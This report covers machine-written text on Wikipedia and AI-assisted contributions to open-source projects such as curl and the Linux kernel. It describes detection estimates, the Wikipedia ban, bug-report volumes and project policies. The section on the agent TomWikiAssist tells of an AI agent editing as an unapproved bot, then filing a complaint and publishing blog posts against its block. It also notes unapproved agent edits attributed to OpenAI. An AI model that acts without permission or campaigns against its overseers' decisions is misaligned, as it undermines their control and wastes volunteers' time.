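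Wikipedia doesn't tag text pasted from a chatbot, so researchers use detectors, programs that estimate from wording and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote a passage. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars and found that about 5% of some 3,000 articles created on English Wikipedia in August 2024 appeared to be machine-written. Some of these covered harmless subjects, and their writers had probably used AI only for help. Others promoted businesses or political causes.

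Detectors miss some machine-written text and flag some text that people wrote. Brooks and colleagues set their thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Hardly anyone could have used a language model to write those articles, so nearly all of these flags were false positives.

Let *p* be the share of new articles that a language model wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether, *q*, is then

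*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The detector flagged 5% of the 3,000 articles, or about 150. At a false positive rate of 1%, some 30 of those were written by people. The true share of machine-written articles was therefore about 4% if the detector caught all of them, and about 8% if it caught only half. Brooks and colleagues presented their results as lower bounds, which is right if the detectors missed at least a fifth of the machine-written articles.

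Later estimates use a detector from the company Pangram Labs, which seems to wrongly flag human writing far less often. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, ran it on 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, none from before ChatGPT's launch.

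Ellia Lebleu, an AI doctoral student at the French research institute Inria, worked with Pangram on a broader estimate and discussed it with the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2026. Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts at the end of 2025 and 15% to 16% in early 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the interview. Lebleu considers these figures a cautious minimum because Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT. In the equation, *f* is then close to zero and *q* = *sp*, so the true share cannot be smaller than the flagged share. If Pangram catches four in five machine-written pages, a flagged share of 20% means a true share of 25%.

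A perfect score on text from before 2022 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, and the sample includes none of them. But even a 1% false positive rate would only lower the minimum from 20% to about 19%.

Lebleu doesn't know whether Wikipedia's rules caused the decline in early 2026 or whether Pangram is missing more text written by newer models. If language models wrote 25% of new pages in both periods, a drop in Pangram's detection rate from 80% to 62% would be enough to produce the whole decline. The March ban came too late to explain much of it, though two earlier rules may have contributed.

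These figures also include drafts, most of which never become articles, so they are a better measure of what reviewers handle than of what readers see. Most of English Wikipedia's articles are also older than ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated, after correcting for detector errors, that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That estimate covers old pages as well as new ones, and includes text that AI only edited, so Wikipedia probably takes in less machine-written text than the web in general.

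### How volunteers find it

Lebleu also co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for machine-written text and repair or remove it. It began in December 2023, when editors chatting on Discord noticed that several odd articles shared stylistic habits. They got ChatGPT to produce similar prose and searched Wikipedia for phrases it often used, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Articles contained wording such as "rich cultural heritage" and "stands as a testament". Some ended with a section explaining why the subject mattered.

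Those phrases were typical of ChatGPT in 2023 and early 2024. By 2025 editors had to look for subtler patterns, such as lists that always have three items and sentences that deny one thing to assert another. People write like this too, so editors look for many such signs together. They also consider behaviour. Someone who posts five articles of several thousand words within five minutes will attract attention however good the prose is, though they might have prepared the articles offline over several months.

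References are often the best evidence that a text is machine-written. Early chatbots invented many of them, and an editor could expose a fake by searching for its title. Models can now search the web, so invented references have become rarer, and the usual fault is a real source that doesn't support the sentence it follows. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its German and French sources existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Somebody who could read both documents had to open them to find this out.

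Wiki Education's staff found the same pattern in the articles that Pangram flagged. They spent much time on repairs, moving some articles back to private drafts and cutting others down to stubs, according to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), a summary of their findings. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports on a panel discussion in which Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source is "where AI usually completely breaks down". Another speaker, the art historian Oliver Wunsch, said he had always found at least one claim in his students' flagged text that the cited source did not support.

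AI Cleanup's guide recommends starting with a suspicious sentence, checking its citation, and then looking through that person's other recent edits. It also recommends asking the person about the text before assuming the worst. Volunteers post cases they can't finish alone on a public noticeboard.

One volunteer built a tool that uses a language model to check whether references support the claims they are cited for. It makes mistakes but finds obvious mismatches faster than a person could. Since 24 September 2026, a version of the Foundation's Paste Check has been on by default on English Wikipedia. Text copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek can carry hidden data about its origin. When Paste Check finds this data, it asks the editor to remove the text or explain why they are keeping it. It cannot recognise AI-generated text that lacks this data.

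Wikipedia articles can rely on machine-written sources even when people write every sentence. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text. Wikipedia articles cited 2,187 of them in more than 30,000 references and footnotes, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). An editor who checks such a reference may confirm that it supports the claim without learning whether the claim is true.

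### From speedy deletion to a ban

Deleting an article from English Wikipedia normally requires a week of public discussion. In August 2025 editors allowed administrators to skip the discussion for pages that obviously came from a language model and that nobody had checked. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes a supporter who argued that quickly generated "bogus content" is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly. A reviewer quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

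The rule requires clear evidence, such as a leftover chatbot remark addressed to the user or references that do not exist. Editors must first rule out other explanations, such as a typo or a dead link, and a high detector score is never enough on its own. The page's creator can object on its talk page or ask for a review after deletion. Lebleu called the rule a "band-aid" because articles without such signs could still stay up for a week.

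On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against generating new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). It did not cover machine-written additions to existing articles. Administrators were meanwhile receiving more and more reports about language models, and on 20 March 2026 editors voted 44 to 2 to accept a broader rule (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to "generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires anyone who saves a raw translation on the site to keep it out of the main encyclopedia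 and label it for review by someone skilled in both languages.

In 2023 the community had considered a ban too harsh, so opinion had changed considerably. But only 46 people voted, out of more than 30,000 regular editors. The result shows near-agreement among editors who follow policy debates, though it is weaker evidence of what other editors think.

German Wikipedia was more divided. Almost two-thirds of voters there supported a ban in February 2026, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The German rules also allow machine translation and the use of AI to find errors and do research.

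Korean Wikipedia instead adopted its own translation tool and later limited its use. More than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, and one user produced over a million in Egyptian Arabic, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). An edition with few writers and many missing articles loses more from a ban. English Wikipedia already covers most major subjects, so it can turn down text that a smaller edition might want.

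### The agent that applied to be an editor

In the first week of March, shortly before the vote, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia. It belonged to an AI agent run by Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent wrote about Long Bets, a site where people make public wagers on the future, and about constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two approaches to training and supervising AI systems.

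According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed the articles and contacted the account, and the agent replied that it was an AI. Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it as an unregistered bot. Wikipedia requires every bot to have approval and a human supervisor, so the editors did not need a new rule to block it.

Editors nevertheless discussed at length on the account's talk page how to handle the case, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook After Getting Banned*. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent filed a complaint about human editors' conduct and published blog posts about the block. In one post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it objected that its edits "cited verifiable sources". Editors therefore had to spend time on the agent's objections as well as its articles.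 Answering a human newcomer's complaint also takes time, but it may persuade that person to keep volunteering.

This case was easy to detect because the account had "Assist" in its name and the agent admitted what it was. If an operator told an agent to pose as a person and edit at a human pace, volunteers could judge it only by its text and sources. In October 2026 the Foundation also reported unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI ran, though none were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

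### What the ban protects, and whom it may turn away

The ban saves reviewers a good deal of arguing. A reviewer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a 3,000-word draft would otherwise have to find the errors and explain each one. Under the ban, she can send the draft back once there is clear evidence that a chatbot wrote it, even if most of the facts are right.

Ross also argues that language models make it harder for editors to know whom to trust. Editors used to judge strangers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and a model can now give anyone's writing both qualities. Models also make promotion cheaper, since a company no longer needs anyone who can imitate Wikipedia's neutral style. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation compared the community's response to an immune system adapting to a new challenge.

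For now, the ban also means that only people may write English Wikipedia's articles, so a better model would not replace them unless the editors changed the rule or failed to notice the replacement. But the guideline's reason for the ban is that machine text often breaks Wikipedia's content policies. If models learn to match each claim to its source, that reason will weaken, and editors who want people to do the writing will need other reasons, such as responsibility or the pleasure of the work. The exception for translation suggests that many editors accept machine-written text when someone can check it against an original.

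Enforcement is a more immediate weakness. A beginner who pastes in a model's raw text is much easier to catch than a veteran who rewrites it, so the ban mostly affects people who don't yet know the rules. Anthropic's Claude sometimes refuses to write Wikipedia articles, citing the encyclopedia's rules. If every large provider's model did the same, many casual users would learn about the ban before breaking it, though anyone could still modify a model with downloadable weights to write the articles anyway.

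Some longtime editors worry about the culture behind such rules. Richard Knipel, who used ChatGPT to draft an article within a week of its release, and Andrew Lih were already concerned in 2023 that Wikipedia was losing its original boldness. In the thread *Forums that forbid AI content*, an editor with 16 years' experience called the English and German rules "extreme AI-purity policies". The editor reported being falsely accused over an article that was mostly their own work, and said that formal complaints to English Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Foundation had failed. This is one side of a dispute that was still unresolved, but one of Zhou and colleagues' participants had a similar complaint.

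In 2024, about 117,000 drafts were either approved by editors or deleted by administrators. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human writing would have flagged about 1,000 of them by mistake, which explains why Wikipedia won't delete a page based on a detector's score alone. The guideline also warns that some people naturally write like language models, and it requires more than stylistic evidence before anyone punishes an editor.

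A detector can correctly identify machine-written text but flag someone who didn't add it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some of her students were flagged because of machine-written passages already in the articles they were editing.

Lebleu thinks it is too early to judge whether the ban works, and nobody has yet measured whether it drives newcomers away. Halfaker and colleagues' findings on early reverts give some reason to worry that it does. But newcomers who depend on pasted text might not have stayed anyway, and some potential good editors may learn more from having a chatbot draft rejected than from having one go unnoticed.

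The effect of a rejection probably depends largely on how it is delivered. Wiki Education's instructors treat a flag as the start of a conversation, and James said she handles flagged work "very carefully". A teacher with one class can do that, but a Wikipedia reviewer with thousands of drafts waiting is more likely to post a standard warning, like those newcomers received in 2007.

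## Automated contributions to open-source projects

English Wikipedia's editors banned machine-written text largely to save their reviewers' time. Open-source maintainers are short of time too, but unlike reviewers of prose, they can use automated tests to reject some bad patches before anyone reads them.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

When a stranger submits a patch, the maintainers have to work out whether it works, whether they want it and whether they can maintain it for years. A language model can cut the time it takes to write the patch from an evening to a few minutes, but it saves the maintainers much less work, partly because an AI-written patch usually looks finished even when it is wrong.

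The effort of writing a patch also used to help maintainers judge strangers, much as coherent prose helped Wikipedia's editors. Robles and German (2026) treat this effort as a signal in *You can contribute if you*. Someone who had spent a weekend learning how a project worked had probably produced something worth reading, and even if the patch was poor, the contributor might be worth teaching. Many people gave up before submitting anything, which kept the review queue short. An AI agent can now write the patch, the description and even the replies to a reviewer's objections.

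The time maintainers spend on automated contributions is easiest to calculate for bug reports. If checking a report takes *t* hours and a share *p* of reports is valid, maintainers spend *t*/*p* hours on checking per valid report. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the valid share of security reports at curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes 30 minutes to check, maintainers spend three hours per valid report at one in six and 12.5 hours at one in 25. The formula does not include the time it takes to write a report, so faster writing helps maintainers only if it raises *p*.

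### curl's bad reports, and then its good ones

Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led curl for almost thirty years. He estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion copies of it, in phones, cars, televisions and other things. Support contracts pay for him and some colleagues to work on it full time, and the project has accepted changes from 1,465 people.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit). It paid out more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, more than 15% of reports in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. He blamed "AI slop" (maintainers' term for low-value machine-made material submitted in quantity), reporters who hid that a chatbot had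 misled them, and others who exaggerated every small fault and never offered to fix one.

Stenberg suspected that the money attracted bad reports, so curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. Money can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no meaningful increase over the same year. Pull requests had not caused curl the same trouble. Each one goes through about 200 automated checks, and nobody at curl needs to look at it until it passes.

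Even then, language models sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed, Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference in February, as Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI*. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, the site that had handled its bounty, after a month of taking reports through GitHub, but it still offered no reward. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a blog post from April, Stenberg reported that the slop had gone. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, and many more described other genuine bugs. Almost every reporter was using AI.

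Ending the bounty may have helped, but it cannot explain why people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same change. People who had seen it were probably more likely to respond, but the poll still suggests that better models and tools were the main cause.

By the formula above, the checking time per valid report was back to about three hours. The total work still grew, because somebody must also write a fix for each vulnerability, work out which versions have the fault and publish a warning. The table assumes that these tasks take eight hours per vulnerability. The numbers of reports are also invented, but the doubling and the shares of valid reports are close to curl's.

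| | 200 reports, 5% valid | 400 reports, 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Checking, at 30 minutes each | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| Vulnerabilities found | 10 | 60 |
| Fixing and announcing them | 80 hours | 480 hours |
| Total work | 180 hours | 680 hours |
| Work per vulnerability | 18 hours | 11 hours |

Each vulnerability takes the maintainers less work in the second case, but they have almost four times as much to do overall. Good reports are also harder to refuse. Some people advise Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI, but he answers that this would leave real vulnerabilities in software used worldwide.

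In May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to the AI posts in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was spending nearly all his time on the reports. He wrote that his wife had worried about his working hours for the first time and that he was concerned for his teammates.

AI companies sent reports too. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Most findings were far less serious. In May, an early scan with Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's security team accepted one, rated low severity. Curl then joined an Anthropic scanning service for open-source projects, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single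 email on 5 November. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se), the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described.

By then curl had begun asking people, from 26 October, to publicly report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity, which make up more than 90% of submissions. "We aim to not drown," Stenberg wrote in a security post in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives*. Any volunteer can now help judge these reports or write the fixes. Attackers can also read public reports, so serious vulnerabilities stay private until curl has fixed them.

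AI has therefore taken over much of the work of finding bugs in curl, leaving people with more judging and fixing to do. AI review programs also comment on proposed changes, and Stenberg says they often find a problem after the human reviewers have finished. But he doesn't think they are good enough to replace those reviewers.

In November somebody published a version of curl that agents had rewritten in another programming language, Rust, for a reported 8,600 dollars. During the roughly three weeks this took, curl's own contributors fixed about 200 bugs, and the copy included none of those fixes. Stenberg concedes that agents could convert each change to curl as it appears, at an average of only about 11 a day. But a copy maintained this way would depend on curl's contributors, much as Grokipedia's first version depended on Wikipedia's editors.

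### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has many more maintainers than curl, but AI-generated vulnerability reports overwhelmed its private security list too. Afroz and colleagues cite a news report in which Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many people run similar models on the same code and find the same faults, and because the list is private, they can't see that someone else has already reported them. The kernel's developers now direct AI-generated reports away from the private list. This sacrifices little secrecy, since an attacker with the same model could find the same faults.

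AI-assisted bug reports to the Linux kernel seem to have improved, as they did at curl. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, has noted fewer worthless reports and more valid ones, according to the news digest *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*. The digest adds that smaller teams may struggle with the volume.

The Linux kernel accepts patches written with AI, but the contributor must disclose the help with an "Assisted-by" tag, and a person must sign the patch and take legal responsibility for it. This suits the kernel's chain of trust because a maintainer who passes on bad code can lose her colleagues' trust, while an AI agent has no such reputation at stake.

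### Pull requests to 294 projects

Security reports are a small part of what outsiders send. Afroz and colleagues looked for a wider effect in 294 popular projects that advertise tasks for beginners. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding those from accounts whose names marked them as bots. They then counted how many arrived each week and how many the maintainers merged.

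They then estimated what would have happened in 2025 without AI-assisted contributions. They used Bayesian structural time series, a method that projects a series' usual level and its ups and downs from one period into the next. They fitted it to data from 2023 and 2024 and forecast 2025. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened.

| | Pull requests | Merge rate (share accepted) |
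|---|---|---|
| All contributors | 6.80% above forecast | 1.06% below |
| Returning contributors | 6.91% above | 3.45% below |
| One-time contributors | 5.84% above | 18.18% below |

One-time contributors are people who submitted a single pull request or issue (a bug report or request) to a project. Their merge rate was about 9 percentage points lower than forecast, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to 41%.

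The 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, and one-time contributors sent only about 25 of them. Most of the extra work for maintainers came from people who had contributed before, some of whom were paid.

Still, one-time contributors had fewer pull requests merged than forecast. If we apply the two merge rates to the weekly totals, maintainers merged about 180 a week, compared with a forecast of about 210. The number they did not merge rose from about 210 to 265. This is a small increase for the average project, about one extra unmerged pull request every five or six weeks. The most affected projects had larger increases, however, and the data end before the busiest months of 2026.

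The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, which ruled out difference-in-differences. Anyone can use a language model to contribute to any public project, so the researchers found no natural group of projects that AI had not touched. Their forecast therefore assumes that 2025 would have continued the pattern of the previous two years. If GitHub grew faster that year for some other reason, or if a poor job market led more people to contribute to build their CVs, the method would count the result as an effect of AI. The researchers also did not identify which pull requests AI had helped to write.

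One busy project can also affect the total. Kibana, Elastic's program for displaying data, received 181 more pull requests a week in 2025 than in 2024. That equals about a third of the total excess over the forecast, although the forecast would have allowed for some growth.

To check their method, the researchers tested it as if the AI wave had arrived in January 2024. A sound method should find no effect at that date. Theirs found none for pull requests but did find one for issues. The number of issues was therefore already changing before 2025, which makes the results for issues less reliable. In 2025, there were 8.12% fewer issues than forecast, although the researchers had expected a rise.

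A lower merge rate could mean that one-time contributors sent worse patches, or that tired maintainers became stricter and rejected good ones. Either would reduce a newcomer's chance of getting a first patch accepted, but better models would fix only the first problem.

### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' own judgments to identify AI slop. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

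Maintainers marked the first automated contribution in July 2024 and very few more before the autumn of 2025. They marked 342 in May 2026 and more than 320 in each of the next two months. Most of the affected projects had fewer than five. About 42% of the total came from two projects, Transformers (a library for running AI models) with 454 and Click (a tool for building command-line programs) with 291.

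Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests labelled slop, or 0.6%. Raskin and colleagues cite a study from before AI coding tools in which projects merged 84.73% of pull requests. The gap between these rates is much less informative than it looks, because a maintainer who labels a pull request slop has usually already decided to reject it.

The typical pull request changed two files and added 33 lines, and the typical rejection took about six hours. The pull requests came mostly from different people, 1,074 in all. Only 4.1% of these senders protested afterwards, and only 13.9% disclosed at the outset that they had used AI.

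In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason for the label, and in another 117 they said only that the work looked machine-made. Some of these pull requests may have been clumsy human work. But many projects close machine-made pull requests without using any of the words in the search, so Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. The spread of the word "slop" may also explain some of the rise in 2026. Their finding that fewer than 1% of projects had used these labels is therefore weak evidence of how many have the problem.

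### Why agents' pull requests can also do well

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier sample of 567 pull requests whose descriptions said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had generated them. Projects merged 83.8% of these, compared with 91.0% of 567 pull requests that the same people had sent to the same projects without declaring an agent's help.

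Projects merged 54.9% of the accepted agent pull requests without changes, compared with 58.5% of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When people revised the agent's work, they most often fixed bugs. Claude helped revise 41.1% of the pull requests that needed changes.

These figures are compatible with a 0.6% merge rate because the samples contain different people. Watanabe and colleagues began with 743 finished pull requests declared as made with Claude Code's help. They needed to match each one with a human pull request by the same person in the same project, and they dropped 176, almost a quarter, because they could not find enough matches. Someone who uses an agent to send one patch to a project they have never worked on would have no human pull request there to match, so this step removed the people whom Afroz and colleagues call one-time contributors.

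The measured success rate of pull requests written with agents depends on which ones a researcher studies. Suppose a project receives 100 of them. Regular contributors send 70, of which the maintainers merge 59, and strangers send 30, of which the maintainers merge three. The overall merge rate is 62%. A researcher who studied only the regulars' pull requests would report 84%, and one who studied only the 15 that the maintainers labelled slop might report that none succeeded.

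Disclosure is another difference. Claude Code automatically added "Generated with Claude Code" to pull request descriptions, but people who expected objections could delete it. The typical agent pull request in the sample was merged in just over an hour, so some authors may have approved their own work. The sample also dates from Claude Code's first two months, in early 2025, when its users were early adopters.

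The comparison by Watanabe and colleagues is still useful because it holds the person and the project constant. It suggests that using an agent lowered the merge rate by about 7 points, though part of that drop comes from people giving the agent different jobs. They used it more often for tests and for tidying existing code, and 39.9% of its pull requests had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. Most of the difference between 84% and nearly nothing must come from who sends the work and what maintainers choose to label.

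This is also why the same tool can help a project's regular contributors and make life harder for newcomers. A maintainer knows from experience whether regular contributors check what their agents produce, but has no such experience with newcomers.

### The rules projects have written

Many projects have responded with written rules. In September 2026 Robles and German compared the policies of 209 projects. They first sorted the policies with a language model, then checked each case by hand. They found that 42 projects prohibit contributions made with AI and 34 allow them on conditions. Most of the others permit them, usually without giving a reason.

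These proportions do not describe open source in general, because half of the projects came from a volunteer-compiled list that includes many known for rejecting AI. The other half came from an earlier survey of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, only 118 of which had any policy on AI. The study is more useful for the reasons that projects give. The table shows how many of the 42 projects that prohibit AI gave each reason, and most gave more than one.

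| Reason for a ban | Projects | What the maintainers argue |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' time | 34 | People can send more than anyone can review |
| Quality of the code | 33 | Errors are subtle and take careful reading to find |
| Copyright | 24 | A model may reproduce code that the project cannot legally use |
| Certifying authorship | 15 | Contributors must declare that they have the right to submit their code |
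| Trust and community | 15 | Reviewers want to discuss code with the person who wrote it |
| Learning | 14 | People who don't write the code don't become maintainers |
| Ethics | 8 | AI companies exploit workers, programmers' code and natural resources |
| Security | 3 | Vulnerabilities may slip past reviewers |

The maintainer of XScreenSaver, a collection of screen savers, put the objection bluntly: "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it." The maintainers of Zig, a programming language, argue that reviewing a first patch is an investment in someone who may become a trusted colleague, and that they get nothing back if the newcomer only passes their comments to a model.

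Robles and German also sorted the bans by main motive, attributing 18 to quality and the burden of maintenance, 16 to uncertainty about copyright and 8 to ethics. Better models could lead the first group to lift its bans, but the change could be slow, since curl's maintainers became busier as the reports they received became better. The second group is waiting for courts and legislators, and the third may keep its bans however good the code becomes.

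All 34 projects that allow AI on conditions require contributors to understand what they submit. Some also want contributors to write the description and answer reviewers themselves. Several projects are stricter about bug reports than about code. NumPy and SciPy, two libraries for scientific computing, accept code written with AI if the contributor discloses it, but they forbid AI-written issue descriptions. Tests can catch much bad code, but a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until someone tries to reproduce it. This matches curl's experience, where the damage came from bad reports rather than bad pull requests.

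Only 17 of the 209 projects treat new and established contributors differently in their rules. Five let trusted people use AI when outsiders may not. Six, including Firefox and the compiler project LLVM, reserve simple tasks for beginners and forbid using AI on those tasks. LLVM's maintainers say such tasks are rarely urgent and exist so newcomers can learn the code.

Rules work only if contributors follow them, so projects also restrict contributions directly. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, or turn pull requests off, and a few projects have stopped accepting outside code. Others accept newcomers only if an existing member vouches for them.

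Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they were likely to adopt. Tighter automated tests were the most common choice, at 73%, while 71% would close suspicious submissions without review and 67% would ask contributors to show that they understood their work. Only 34% expected to bring in more people to sort submissions, the one listed measure that would add to review capacity.

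The popular measures take little effort, and they probably work best against people who send the same kind of patch to dozens of projects. But they also catch beginners, whose first patches tend to be rough. Before language models, a mentor could see from a newcomer's mistakes what the newcomer had misunderstood. One mentor told a mailing list that reviewing now felt like doing "free work for robots". Another wrote that 2026 was the first year in ten that their organisation had blocked anyone. Some groups within the Python project took that year off from mentoring because of burnout. Contributors take years to become maintainers, so a project that turns beginners away could look healthy for some time before it runs short of maintainers.

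## Maintainers who use agents, and the outsiders they no longer need

Most projects that tightened their rules in 2026 wanted to keep out bad patches. A few, whose maintainers use agents themselves, went further and now refuse strangers' code even when it is good. One reason is that a maintainer can now often get a patch from an agent with less effort than it takes to judge a stranger's.

### Instructing an agent or reviewing a stranger

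Suppose a maintainer takes *R* hours to review a stranger's patch and a share *m* of such patches is good enough to merge. She then spends *R*/*m* hours on review for each change she accepts, just as curl's maintainers spent more time per valid report when fewer reports were valid. If she makes the change herself, she needs *U* hours to understand the problem and more hours to write the code. An agent replaces the writing with *A*, the time she takes to instruct it and check its work. The agent becomes the cheaper choice when

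*U* + *A* < *R*/*m*

The table compares her options, using invented figures.

| How she gets one accepted change | Half of strangers' patches are good | All of them are good |
|---|---|---|
| Review patches, at 2 hours each | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Write it herself (1 hour to understand, 6 to write) | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Use an agent (1 hour to understand, 1.5 to instruct and check) | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
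| Use a better agent (1 hour to understand, 0.5 to instruct and check) | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Before agents, both the average stranger and one whose patches were always good saved the maintainer time. With the weaker agent, she does better without the average stranger but still gains from the one whose patches are always good. With the better agent, she saves time by turning both away. The comparison counts only her time, not the hours strangers spend writing patches.

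A maintainer can check an agent's code faster than a stranger's. Robles and German explain that when she directs an agent, she already understands the problem and knows the project. With a stranger's patch, she must also work out what the person intended and whether the change fits the rest of the program.

The share of good patches can be very low. Pi, an open-source coding agent, automatically closes submissions from people its maintainers have not approved, and the maintainers can reopen the ones they want. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher, they eventually merged 60 of 714 automatically closed pull requests, or about 8%. Reviewing all 714 for even ten minutes each would have taken about two hours per merged patch. The true share of useful patches may be higher, since some people probably gave up when a program closed their work. The rate was higher for issues, about 26% of which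 were reopened or followed by a fix.

Osinga (2026), in *Moving to issues as the new PRs*, wrote that agents often produce better code than first-time contributors do. He works on goose, an open-source AI agent that had 184 pull requests waiting. If outsiders use the same agents as maintainers, their patches may be good and still add little that the maintainers could not get themselves.

The formula leaves out the chance that the stranger becomes a colleague. Suppose the maintainer values the teaching in each review at one hour of her time. Reviewing a good patch then takes a net one hour, less than the 1.5 hours for the better agent. Her choice depends on how many newcomers she expects to stay.

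### Five projects that restrict outside code

Robles and German call the result a stewardship community. A small core decides who may write the code, while other people shape the software through reports, requests and discussion. The term comes from land trusts, which look after land for the long term while the public uses and helps care for it. An open-source licence still lets anyone copy and change the code, but it has never required maintainers to review anyone's changes.

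Robles and German chose five projects to show how the arrangement works, so their examples say nothing about how common it is.

| Project | Who may contribute code | What other people may do |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Staff and, at most, people they invite | Report bugs, analyse causes, request features |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers only | Report and isolate bugs, test websites, discuss design and standards |
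| Swamp, an automation tool | The company's own team | Report problems and request features |
| Symfony Language Tools, which help editors understand code written with the Symfony web framework | Maintainers, mostly through agents | Describe problems in detail, with an agent's help if they like |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Maintainers and people they have vouched for | Open issues, join discussions, ask for someone to vouch for them |

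Codex used to accept outside code after strict checks on where it came from. Robles and German describe its later policy as invitation only, but a copy of its contribution guide at Tech Dev Notes rules out outside code altogether. The stated reason is that useful changes require knowledge of Codex's architecture and limits elsewhere in the system.

Swamp's maintainers use agents to handle problems that outsiders report. According to a copy of the project's guide posted by System Initiative, the company that makes Swamp, a maintainer types a command under a new issue, and Claude traces the problem through the code and writes a plan in the same thread. Maintainers comment on the plan and can have Claude revise it. Engineers then carry it out with agents they control, and the person who reported the problem gets credit.

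The maintainer of Symfony Language Tools turned off pull requests as an experiment. He explained on the Symfony blog that he had directed agents to write most of the code, and that starting again from a good issue could be faster than reviewing and reshaping somebody's patch. He lacks the user's knowledge of the exact application, settings and action that caused a failure. A good report supplies this, which reduces *U* in the formula. He also wants to find out what gets lost when people cannot send code. He left pull requests open on the much larger main Symfony project because its community depends on them.

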